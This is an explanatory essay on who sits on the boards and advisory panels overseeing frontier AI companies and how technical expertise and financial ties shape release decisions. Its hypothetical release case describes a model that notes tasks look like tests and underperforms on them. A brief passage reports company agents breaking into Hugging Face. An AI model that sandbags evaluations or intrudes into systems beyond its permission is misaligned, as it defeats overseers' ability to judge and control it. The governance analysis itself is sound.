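# Who Sits on the Boards and Advisory Panels That Govern Frontier AI, and What Technical Expertise Changes

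## Boards, advisory panels and kinds of expertise

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and small groups of company directors, executives, and advisers to companies and governments make or shape the main decisions about them. A group's composition is the mix of what its members know, where they have worked and who pays them. It includes their affiliations, meaning their past and present ties to employers, funders and investments. When a company holds back a model or a government drops a rule, someone usually attributes the decision to the composition of the group behind it, sometimes correctly.

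### Who has a say in a release

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to sell it. One team's tests put the model's skill at breaking into computer networks just below the level at which the company's rules require stronger safeguards. Another team gives the model better tools and gets a result just above that level. In some of the transcripts, the model remarks that the task looks like a test, so the lower score may be unreliable. Someone has to decide whether to sell the model even though nobody has shown that it is either safe or dangerous.

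OpenAI has a fairly clear formal process for deciding on releases. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, an internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative in practice makes the final decision among the executives. The rules forbid the release of a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Deciding what counts as sufficient is an important judgment, because no test score can settle it. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, ranks above the executives. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the SSC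 can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Anthropic's route is harder to trace. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on a question like this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, does identify one case where approval is compulsory. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because of marginal risk (roughly, the danger its model adds to what other developers' models already pose), its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors.

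The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) can advise the White House on releases of this kind, but it has no vote on this one.

A board is the group of directors who hold legal authority over a company or nonprofit and can normally dismiss its chief executive. Each director owes the organisation a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and loyally in its interests rather than in private ones. In an ordinary company that mostly means looking after the shareholders' money. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public mission. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in the agreements behind its 2025 restructuring, which require the company to consider only its mission when it makes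 safety and security decisions, as the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out. On paper, then, an OpenAI director may consider revenue when the board discusses prices but must ignore it when the board discusses the ambiguous model, though directors may not be able to separate the two in practice.

A board committee is a smaller group of directors to whom the board gives a task and sometimes the power to decide. An advisory panel gives advice but cannot make the decision. The Safety Advisory Group is an advisory panel even though its members are company insiders. So is the Frontier Risk Council, a group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners whom OpenAI planned to bring in to work with its own teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

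### Kinds of expertise

Whether a board has enough experts depends on what those experts need to be able to do. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) offers the most useful distinction, which the two sociologists drew from their own work. A sociologist who goes to study physicists starts out knowing no physics. After a while she may know enough to hold an interesting conversation with them, which Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. She rarely reaches contributory expertise, which is enough to add something to the physics. A review of their later book in American Scientist (2008) notes that contributory expertise takes skill and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing experiments and cannot fully write down.

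An argument in 2000 between Harry Collins and Barry Barish, then director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, suggests that interactional expertise is more than bluffing. Collins had never built an interferometer, but he had spent years talking to people who did, and he was borrowing his case from a disaffected LIGO scientist. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints part of the transcript. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise far enough, and that the four-kilometre instruments needed only their extra length to reach the required sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the same configuration as the big machines, which would recycle their laser power. It had not. When Collins asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration, Barish said of course it could, though he thought of it as dull engineering and nothing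 fundamental.

A director could similarly ask whether the testers ran the ambiguous model with the tools and safeguards that customers will get. She would need to know that the answer matters and be able to recognise a bad one, but she would not need to have trained a model herself.

That standard is hard to meet. Collins had immersed himself in the field for nearly a decade when he passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a blind question-and-answer test, and the test excluded mathematical questions. Collins and Evans also suggest, as a still untested idea, that this fluency decays or gets distorted without regular contact with practitioners. If they are right, it should decay quickly in AI. They also warn that a clear explanation of a science makes people who do not understand it feel that they do, which is a risk for anyone who reads board papers. Reading the technical literature is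 not enough either. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reader's notes on their fuller scheme, places such "primary source knowledge" below interactional expertise, because the reader may not know which papers the field cares about.

Most directors without a research background will probably fall short of interactional expertise. *Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* proposes a category for people who know enough to ask researchers useful questions as the work goes on, without becoming interactional experts. That seems a realistic target for a busy director, and good questions are useful even when the director cannot fully judge the answers.

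All of this expertise is narrow. Collins and Evans argue that scientists have nothing special to offer on technical questions outside their own specialism, so a distinguished chip designer is not necessarily an expert on whether a safety test works. People without credentials can also have expertise that matters. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in northern England, the local sheep farmers knew things about grazing and rainwater on the fells that the official scientists needed and did not have. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) argue in *Expertise revisited II* that the farmers looked irrelevant because the scientists had framed the problem as one of radioactive isotopes in soil and vegetation. A company could make a similar mistake with the ambiguous model. It needs machine-learning researchers to work out what the test scores mean, but to judge what attackers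 would do with the model it needs people who defend networks for a living, some of whom have no degree.

Oversight expertise, by contrast, is experience in law, finance, security, regulation or running large organisations that helps a member supervise managers. A former bank regulator may not know how a capability test works, but she has seen executives bring a board bad news the evening before a vote, and she will ask why the second team's result arrived so late. She is applying skill from another field, which Collins and colleagues argue succeeds only if the person also has interactional expertise in the new field. If she has none, she may not realise that there should have been a second result.

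In AI, Zico Kolter, the machine-learning professor who chairs OpenAI's SSC, has contributory expertise. A journalist who has covered AI laboratories for ten years and can follow a dispute about whether a test understates a model's abilities has interactional expertise. The former bank regulator has oversight expertise. "Technical expertise" is a looser term that covers anyone who can judge the evidence first-hand because they know enough about how AI systems work, how they fail and how researchers test them. It would include Kolter and might include the journalist.

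Boards are hard to place in this classification because committee members mostly rely on interactional expertise yet contribute to technical decisions. Collins and colleagues admit that they have no solution to this problem, but doubt that it does much practical harm. They are more concerned about power, and think that in many circumstances a purely interactional expert should not have the authority that goes with the professionals' responsibility. Under company law, however, a director's vote counts the same regardless of what she knows.

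Expertise also does not settle everything a board has to decide. Collins and colleagues separate the technical phase of a decision, which concerns what is true, from the political phase, which concerns what people want and how much risk they will accept. The two phases are aspects of one problem and need not come in order. Whether the model would help a novice break into a hospital's network is a technical question, but how much of that risk to tolerate in return for the model's benefits is a political one, on which Kolter has no more authority than the regulator. Collins and colleagues hold that decision-makers need not follow expert advice but must not misrepresent it. Applied to a company, this rule would let a chief executive overrule his Safety Advisory Group, but not announce afterward that the group was satisfied.

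### From appointment to decision

How much expertise changes the decisions of a board or panel depends on who appoints its members, what they know and want, what information reaches them, and how much power they hold.

The makeup of a board or panel depends on who appoints its members. OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the operating company. At Anthropic, the Trust appoints four of the seven directors and the founders control the other three seats. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026, and they also helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

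Members' motives can cancel out the effect of their expertise. A director may understand a model's test results perfectly and still favour launching it because she holds shares in the company or sincerely thinks the benefits outweigh the risks.

The information a committee receives is the easiest part to overlook. A committee that hears only the lower of the two scores is, in effect, deciding about a different model. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and moved its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage. Such a change could make the SSC much better or worse informed, even if its membership stays the same.

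These bodies' powers range from the SSC's right to stop a release to a panel's right to send a letter. Stokel-Walker adds that having a legal right to intervene is different from using it. Outsiders can rarely check whether a body has used its right. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told him that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it does not have to make much public. The public can see appointments and many decisions, but not most of what happens between them.

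### Composition and its rivals

A composition-based explanation of a body's decision is the claim that different members with the same information, powers and outside pressures would have decided differently. The explanation fails if any step between the members' appointment and the decision is missing. For example, a brilliant evaluator's presence on a panel can't explain a launch if the panel met only after it.

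An explanation based on a board's composition also has to be more convincing than the alternatives, and there are usually several. Some time after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) what it called "deep access" to its internal models and systems. The board's composition might explain this, since the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, but so might the break-in itself. Legal pressure is another possible explanation, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued OpenAI in the same week. The lawsuit alone is a weak explanation because four such agreements presumably took longer than a week to negotiate, though the company may have expected it. OpenAI also tied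 the move to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ITPro treats this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but the sentence it quotes doesn't go that far. Christiano may still have influenced the decision, but nothing in the sequence of events shows that he did.

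Incidents and law are often the strongest alternatives to directors' expertise as explanations for a company's decisions, because they would push almost any board in the same direction. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices line up with new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and probably no board would have refused to do so. Competition has a similar effect. A company that expects a competitor to release an equally capable model next month has a reason to launch, whoever its directors are. Anthropic's provision for marginal risk explicitly takes other developers' conduct into account.

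The most troublesome rival explanation is the preferences of whoever appointed the members. If a president who dislikes regulation appoints advisers who share that view, their advice will match both their backgrounds and the eventual policy, but the policy might have been the same without them. If so, crediting the advisers would mistake a selection effect for influence, since they were appointed for views they already held.

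These explanations can also combine. An accident may lead a company to appoint a safety researcher, who then changes its next decision. Composition would be a cause of that decision, even though the accident prompted the appointment.

The question has become pressing in late 2026 because companies are setting up several new oversight bodies. The accord's signatories say they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

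## How technical expertise changes a decision

A technically expert director has only one vote, so most of her effect on a decision has to come earlier, while the board is working out what the evidence means. Suppose the company with the ambiguous model has five board members: a machine-learning researcher, a former bank regulator, a lawyer, an economist and a retired software executive. The company's rules require stronger safeguards if a model can complete half of 40 simulated network break-ins. Those safeguards would take two months to build, and the managers want to launch now. Their report gives a score of 18 out of 40, or 45%. An appendix gives the second team's score with better tools, 22 out of 40, or 55%.

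### Before the vote

The researcher would know that the 45% depends on the tools, time limit and number of attempts the testers allowed, as well as on the model, and that changing any of these could move the score by more than the five points separating it from the limit. She would also check which version of the model the testers used, because the company may have continued training it afterward. Most readers would attribute the score to the model alone, and the regulator could follow every sentence of the report without knowing that these details mattered.

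A missing test is harder to spot because nothing on the page points to it. Suppose the testers gave the model one attempt at each break-in. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attackers can try again, at least where failed attempts don't set off an alarm. The researcher would probably think of repeated attempts, but it would take a network defender to judge how often failed ones go unnoticed.

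The score is also much less precise than it looks. If the 40 tasks are a fair sample of the break-ins that matter, a result of 45% is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 30% to 60%, using the usual 95% margin of error. The limit is well inside that range. Shrinking the margin to five points either way would take nearly 400 tasks. The second team's range is about 40% to 70%, so a manager would have statistical grounds to dismiss the gap between the two scores as noise. The researcher still has reason to take the higher score seriously, because she knows that better tools tend to help and that customers and attackers will bring their own.

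Suppose the transcripts also show that in six of the first team's 40 tasks, the model wrote that the task looked like a test, and that it completed only one of those six. Without them, its score is 17 out of 34, which is exactly the limit. This gives the board a reason to ask for the six tasks to be rerun in a more realistic setting. It doesn't show that the model was deliberately underperforming, since artificial-looking tasks might be harder.

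To change a decision, a researcher on the board has to challenge managers who know far more about the model than she does. The head of research can easily answer a general worry by describing how thorough his teams are. He will find it harder to deflect a question that has a short factual answer, such as how many attempts the model got or who decided to put a result in an appendix. The researcher is also more likely than a non-expert to notice if he answers a different question. But she depends on managers to tell her which tests exist. If they expect her to ask hard questions, they may run a missing test before the meeting, or they may tell the board less.

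Expertise can support less caution as well as more. The researcher might find that the second team's tools accidentally gave away the answers to five of its 22 break-ins, which would reduce the alarming result to 17 and weaken the case for delay. She might also find a middle course her colleagues had not considered, such as releasing the model to a few vetted customers while the testers repeat the work.

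### The arithmetic of five votes

The French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives a rough idea of how much one expert's vote is worth. It applies to yes-or-no questions with a right answer, such as whether the model is over the limit. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

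If each of the five directors is right 60% of the time, exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, exactly four 25.9%, and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time.

Suppose the researcher is right 90% of the time, while the other four members are still right 60% of the time and vote their own views. When she is right, the board needs at least two of the four to agree with her, which happens 82% of the time. When she is wrong, it needs at least three to outvote her, which happens 48% of the time. The board is therefore right about 79% of the time (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.48), compared with 90% if her colleagues all defer to her. In 100 decisions, independent voting would correct about five of her mistakes but overrule her about 16 times when she was right. Under these assumptions, the board should follow her even if all four colleagues disagree, because her judgment alone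 has 9 to 1 odds of being right, while their combined judgment has only about 5 to 1 (1.5⁴).

| How the five directors decide | Chance the board is right |
|---|---|
| All are right 60% of the time and vote independently | 68% |
| The same, but in half of all decisions they share one source and vote alike | 64% |
| One expert is right 90% of the time, and the others (60%) vote their own view | 79% |
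| All defer to an expert who is right 90% of the time | 90% |
| All defer to an expert who is right only 60% of the time on this question | 60% |
| The expert (90%) explains the evidence, which raises the others to 70%, and all vote their own view | 89% |

The independence assumption is the weakest part of this argument for a real board. Five directors who read the same management report are likely to make the same mistakes. If directors always reach the same conclusion, the board is right 60% of the time however many members it has, whereas eleven independent directors would be right about 75% of the time. The expert's 90% assumes that she sees the second team's result, and if the managers leave it out, she may be as wrong as everyone else. A second machine-learning researcher with the same training would also add less than the theorem implies, because the two would tend to miss the same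 things.

A more obvious danger of deference is that the expert may not deserve the trust. If the other four members are each right 60% of the time, deferring to her beats independent voting only if she is right more than about 73% of the time. She may be right far more often than that about what the test scores mean, and far less often about how criminals would use the model. If she is right only 60% of the time on the second question and everyone follows her, the board does worse than if it had treated her as an ordinary member. The board has no good way to measure whether she is above 73%, because it makes few decisions of this kind and may never learn whether a model it held back would have done any harm.

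The arrangement in the last row of the table is more attractive. If the researcher explains the evidence well enough to raise her colleagues' accuracy from 60% to 70%, and they then vote their own view, the board is right about 89% of the time, nearly as often as under complete deference. If she is right only 60% of the time on the question, the board is still right 81% of the time. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because colleagues who learned about the subject from her would share some of her errors.

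The theorem also counts every mistake as equally bad. For this company, launching a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than delaying a safe one by two months, so a board could reasonably want more than a bare majority before approving a launch.

### Accountants and bankers

No experiment has compared AI companies with and without expert directors, so the closest evidence comes from other industries, where boards have added financial experts in large numbers.

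Defond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, studied 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees, the groups of directors that oversee companies' accounts. All the appointments came before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law, required public companies to disclose whether their audit committee had a financial expert. For each appointment, they measured the abnormal return over three days, which is the part of the share price's movement that the wider market does not explain. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert but did not react to other kinds of financial expertise. Most of the gain was at companies whose governance was already fairly strong.

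The distinction between kinds of financial expert had been controversial. The first proposal for the rule covered mainly accounting experts, but the final version also admitted people with broader financial backgrounds. If investors were right, the broader definition let in people whose skills didn't help with the committee's job. In the case of the ambiguous model, the equivalent would be appointing a successful technology executive and counting him as the AI expert.

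If a share price moves within a short window around an announcement, it is fairly likely that the announcement moved it. But the price change shows only what investors expected, not whether the accounts improved, and a company that appoints an accountant may also be signalling other reforms. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, a smaller study with similar limits, covers 136 announcements between 1990 and 2001, most of them by small companies on NASDAQ. It also reports that prices rose when the new member had financial expertise.

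Having experts on a board does not necessarily make an institution safer. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. Many people had blamed the crisis on nearly the opposite problem, bank directors who did not understand what their banks were doing.

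*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010), an earlier draft, describes the design in detail. The sample covered 193 to 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. The researchers counted as experts directors who worked at a financial institution, had a finance job elsewhere, invested professionally, or taught finance, accounting, economics or business. Experts made up only 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. When the crisis began, two of JP Morgan Chase's 12 independent directors were experts.

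Share prices in the sample fell by an average of 40% in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose share of experts was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks) lost about five percentage points more. After the researchers controlled for each bank's property lending, deposits and mortgage-backed securities, the association disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger banks. Larger banks with more experts had also entered the crisis with a thinner cushion of capital to absorb losses.

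One explanation is that the experts served shareholders well. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue banks, so shareholders keep the profits from a gamble and pass on part of the losses. A director who understands this may sensibly support more risk. An AI company is in a similar position if it earns the revenue from a launch while hospitals and banks bear the losses from break-ins. An expert who saw her duty as maximising the company's value might be better than her colleagues at finding reasons to launch.

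But these are correlations. A bank that wants to take risks may recruit financiers, and would have taken the same risks without them. Minton and colleagues say as much in the draft, and add that such banks might have done even worse without experts. By 2014 they could reject one version of the objection, that powerful chief executives pick experts who will approve their plans. A whole board, or its shareholders, could still have chosen people who shared their taste for risk. The result also seems to depend on who counts as an expert. In the draft, Minton and colleagues mention a rival study by Fernandes and Fich, who measured average years of banking experience and got very different results.

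Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking*, found a similar pattern at 200 small German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. More financial expertise on the supervisory board went with more risk and no better performance. They suspect that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. The association is still only a correlation, but finding it at such different banks makes it less likely to be specific to large American ones.

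### Digital and AI expertise

The best-known work on technology expertise comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR). In 2019 its researchers searched the biographies of directors at large American companies for 275 words and phrases that they took as signs of digital knowledge. They called a board "digitally savvy" if at least three directors qualified. About 24% of boards met this standard, and their companies outperformed others by roughly 30% on several measures. Companies with only one or two such directors did no better than the rest. One board chair told the researchers, "When we had two, they talked mostly to each other."

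The update, *Digitally Savvy Boards* (Weill, Woerner and colleagues, 2025), covers 2,788 companies with revenues above $1 billion and the biographies of 28,779 directors. By the 2019 standard, 72% of boards were digitally savvy, and the researchers found no statistically significant link with financial performance. They then wrote a new list of 162 words that included more AI terms, and 26% of boards qualified. Those boards' companies had an average return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' money) 10.9 percentage points above their industry, while the other 74% averaged 3.8 points below.

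In *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, Weill, Woerner and Banner present these results as if the boards caused the performance, but the data can't show that. Successful companies can attract sought-after directors, and a director at a company that does well out of AI has good reason to mention AI in her biography. The savvy companies were also much larger, with market values averaging $15.5 billion above their industry. The link reappeared only after the researchers changed the word list, which makes it less convincing. They may well be right that knowledge that was rare in 2019 had become ordinary by 2024. They could test the new list by fixing it now and checking whether it predicts performance in later years.

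It isn't clear how many boards have AI expertise. According to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, the share of directors at S&P 500 companies with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. Yet Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* reports that two in three companies in the same index have someone with AI skills among their non-executive directors. Counting companies instead of directors doesn't explain the gap, because on boards of eleven, 2.7% of directors could reach at most about 30% of companies. The two sources must be defining expertise differently. According to an analysis by the accounting firm EY, reported by Corporate Compliance Insights, the AI experience that the largest American companies cite for a director can be anything from running a company that is expanding its use of AI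 to completing a certificate in AI ethics.

*Enhancing AI Governance*, a study by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood for the MSCI Institute, tried to measure whether boards use their AI experts. It followed 1,120 large and mid-sized companies in developed countries from December 2021 to June 2025. The share with at least one AI expert on the board grew from 15% to 25%, but by the end only 14% met the study's definition of integrated expertise. An integrated expert had to be independent, have a financial stake or the prospect of one, sit on fewer than four boards, and hold a leadership role or a seat on a major committee. Experts most often failed the last condition, which matters because committees do much of a board's work.

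Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 read the biographies and voted on whether each director was an expert. Their reported accuracy was 97%, based on a manual check of 254 biographies. But only about 2% of the directors were experts, so a program that answered "no" every time would have scored about as well if experts were equally rare in the sample. It would be more useful to know how many real experts the model missed and how many of the directors it labeled as experts were not. This is a fair example of what a technical member can add, because most readers would accept the 97% figure, which is correct but incomplete.

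The study doesn't measure results either, so it can't show that integrated experts lead to better decisions. Its test of motivation would also be a poor fit for an AI safety committee. A director passes if she owns at least $150,000 of the company's shares or if the company has a share-ownership policy for directors. In a decision about the ambiguous model, though, owning shares might be a reason to trust her less.

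### Staff, outside evaluators and committees

A board without a technical expert can ask the company's own staff for help, hire outsiders to test the model, or give the subject to a committee with more time. Even a board with an expert will need most of these, because a part-time director cannot rerun 40 break-ins herself.

The staff know the most, and the second team could explain to the directors in ten minutes why its tools made a difference. But the team works for the managers whose launch plan is in question, and in most companies those managers decide who presents to the board and for how long. The board can reduce this problem by meeting the team without its managers or by letting it send concerns directly to a committee. The directors would then hear two confident accounts of the same tests, and someone on the board would still have to judge between them.

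Outside evaluators' careers don't depend on the company's managers, though the company may pay them and controls what they can see. They are most useful for checking a definite claim, such as whether a model's score stays below 50% when it gets ten attempts. But someone has to think of asking for ten attempts, and if the managers write the contract, the evaluators may do excellent work on the wrong question. After they deliver their report, they have no vote, and they usually aren't at the meeting where a manager argues that their findings are less worrying than they look. In a foreword to the MSCI study, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors suggests a milder version of the same idea, in which an independent expert reports to the board regularly. That expert could at least learn what the board tends to overlook, but the directors could stop inviting her.

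A technology committee mainly gives a board more time to discuss technology strategy. One director told Weill and colleagues that before the company had such a committee, strategic technology issues got perhaps 10% of the audit committee's time and 20% of the full board's. Afterward, the full board spent 40% of its time on them. Almost all the directors interviewed favoured technology committees, although people who sit on boards that have them are not neutral judges. In 2024, 15% of S&P 500 boards had a technology committee.

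More time does not help much if nobody on the committee knows which test is missing. Three generalists could spend a day on the evaluation report and come away more confident in the 45% than before. But if the committee has experts, the rest of the board may stop thinking about the subject and approve whatever the committee sends it. The calculation for deferring to an expert then applies to deferring to the committee.

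None of the substitutes can do everything an expert member can. She can follow up an evasive answer on the spot, insist on a test before the vote, vote against the launch if the managers refuse, and attend the next meeting without an invitation.

### Generalists and specialists

Many company lawyers and governance scholars doubt that boards should set aside seats for experts. In *Board Oversight of AI*, a memo for the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, Gesser, Juergens and colleagues (2026) accept that directors must supervise technical matters that put the whole company at risk, but they don't conclude that a director has to be a specialist. Morrison (2026) summarises the memo's practical objections in *Director AI Expertise Considerations & Alternatives*: few people have both deep AI knowledge and the qualifications to sit on a public company's board, AI is fundamental to relatively few companies,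 and the other directors may defer too much to a designated expert.

Nili and Shapira argue in *Specialist Directors* that recruiting directors for their expertise has drawbacks. They draw on company filings from 2016 to 2022 and interviews with people who choose directors. When every large company looks for the same few experts, some will settle for candidates who are too busy or don't understand the business, and who contribute little on the board's other topics. Adding seats for these experts slows the board down. Companies can also appoint experts for show. Nili and Shapira found companies that credited their directors with more and more skills in published tables although nobody's expertise had changed, and pairs of companies that listed different expertise for the same person.

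One objection to appointing an expert is that she can make discussion of her own subject worse, because the other directors defer to her too much and stop checking for themselves. In the release decision, the regulator might have asked why the second team's result was in an appendix if no machine-learning researcher had been on the board. Instead, she assumed the researcher would have mentioned it if it mattered, but the researcher was focused on the statistics and never wondered about the appendix.

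Generalists also have as much say as the researcher in how much risk to accept, and they bring knowledge she probably lacks, such as knowledge of liability. A board has plenty of other work too, including replacing the chief executive if necessary.

Most of these objections are about ordinary companies. A retailer that uses AI to manage its stock may do well with an outside adviser. For a company that builds frontier models, judging whether a model is dangerous is close to the centre of the business. Nili and Shapira themselves think a flight safety expert is likely to be useful on Boeing's board, because safety is critical to the company's survival. When shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing in their oversight duties, the settlement required the company to appoint a new director with expertise in aviation safety and to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation,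 engineering or product safety oversight. By the same reasoning, a frontier AI company is one of the relatively few that need specialists on the board.

Leaving the expert off the board does not remove the danger of deference, because generalists who can't judge the evidence will still defer to somebody. On most boards that will be the managers who want to launch, whereas an expert director has a duty to supervise those managers.

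A better answer to deference is to have more than one expert and to raise everyone else's level of knowledge. By the jury arithmetic, five independent directors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right answer about 84% of the time. That is more often than a board with one expert who is right 90% of the time and four colleagues who are right 60% of the time and vote their own view. Several of the investors who discussed the MSCI study with Tufford and colleagues in April 2026 also thought that the minimum level of AI knowledge across the whole board might matter more than any single expert. It is unclear whether a few briefings could raise directors from 60% to 70%, given that Harry Collins needed years among physicists before he could ask Barry Barish a good question.

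After OpenAI replaced most of its board in November 2023, two board recruiters said it needed both generalists and AI experts. In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023), Greg Lau of RSR Partners said that the economist Larry Summers and the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor would bring order, but that the company also needed directors more steeped in AI. Patricia Lenkov wanted legal, cybersecurity and governance experience as well. That mix seems about right for a frontier company. At least two directors should be able to judge an evaluation themselves, preferably with different backgrounds so that they don't miss the same things. The generalists should make them explain their reasoning before anyone votes. The bank studies are a reason to consider these experts' motives as well as their knowledge.

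## How members' employers and financial ties change a decision

The researcher on the five-member board probably learned how AI models behave by working for a company that builds them, perhaps this one, and she may still own shares in it. The job gave her knowledge the board needs, but it may also have given her reasons to want the launch. A member has a conflict of interest if a tie gives her a private stake in the decision. Ties can also influence members in ways that have little to do with money, which conflict-of-interest rules mostly ignore.

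### Four routes

The simplest way a tie to a company can change a member's decision is through private gain. If the launch goes ahead, the researcher's shares rise or the company renews her consulting contract. She may also hope the company will hire her when her term ends.

A shared outlook is harder to spot because the member is sincere. Someone who spent ten years releasing models that mostly turned out fine may find the second team's result less alarming than an outsider would, and selling her shares wouldn't change that. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this cultural capture. One policy expert interviewed for the paper described executives promoting the idea that "the builders" understand AI too well to be afraid of it.

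Ties also give members privileged information. A former employee may know that the company always runs a second set of tests, and which manager to ask for the results. A member who still works for a competitor could also tell her employer what she hears. American law allows this risk at the regional Federal Reserve Banks, whose directors, as Adams describes, keep their private-sector jobs while they serve.

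Finally, a member can give colleagues from her employer access to the group. She takes their calls and suggests them as witnesses, so the group hears their side early, regardless of how she votes. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The second seat looks like a result of access, although a company of Microsoft's size might have got it anyway.

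A member's expertise usually comes with ties to an employer or industry, because she acquired both in the same job. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and turn to dominant technology companies, which have it but also have a stake in the outcome. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. At a hearing, they offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and claims that suited the company. Listeners need some expertise of their own to tell the two apart. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2023) see the same problem when bankers become bank supervisors, since they know how to enforce the rules better but may go easy on their former peers.

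### How a stake moves the threshold

The following calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows how a tie can change a vote without changing what the member knows. Let q be the chance that the release is safe, B the benefit if it is safe, and L the loss if it is not. Approving the release brings an expected benefit of qB and an expected loss of (1 − q)L, while holding it back brings neither. Approval is worthwhile if qB > (1 − q)L, or q > L/(L + B). If L is 9 and B is 1, the release must be more than 90% likely to be safe.

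If one director owns shares that make a successful launch worth an extra 2 to her, her B rises to 3 and her threshold falls to 9/12, or 75%. Suppose she and a colleague without shares agree about all the evidence and both put the chance that the model is safe at 80%. She votes yes and he votes no.

The effect is larger if her shares rise on the day of the launch and she can sell before any harm appears. She then gains 2 even if the model is unsafe, so her L drops to 7 and her threshold to 70%. A stake in a competitor could raise the threshold instead. A higher estimate of harm could also raise it, and a director who puts the harm from an unsafe release at 19 will insist on 95%. She may have picked up that estimate from her employer, and it may also be right.

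None of this matters if the evidence is clear. All these directors vote yes at 97% and no at 50%, so an average over many votes will understate how much ties matter in close ones. You can't identify the bias from the vote alone, because a yes can come from a low threshold or a high estimate of q. A shared outlook is even harder to separate from expertise, since both change the estimate itself.

### Drug advisers

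The best evidence about individual votes comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts whether to approve drugs. The committees only advise, but their members vote on the record and declare relevant financial ties.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined the transcripts of 221 meetings that the FDA's drug centre held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie. Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug, and 34 of those votes were unanimous, so they couldn't show any difference in how members voted.

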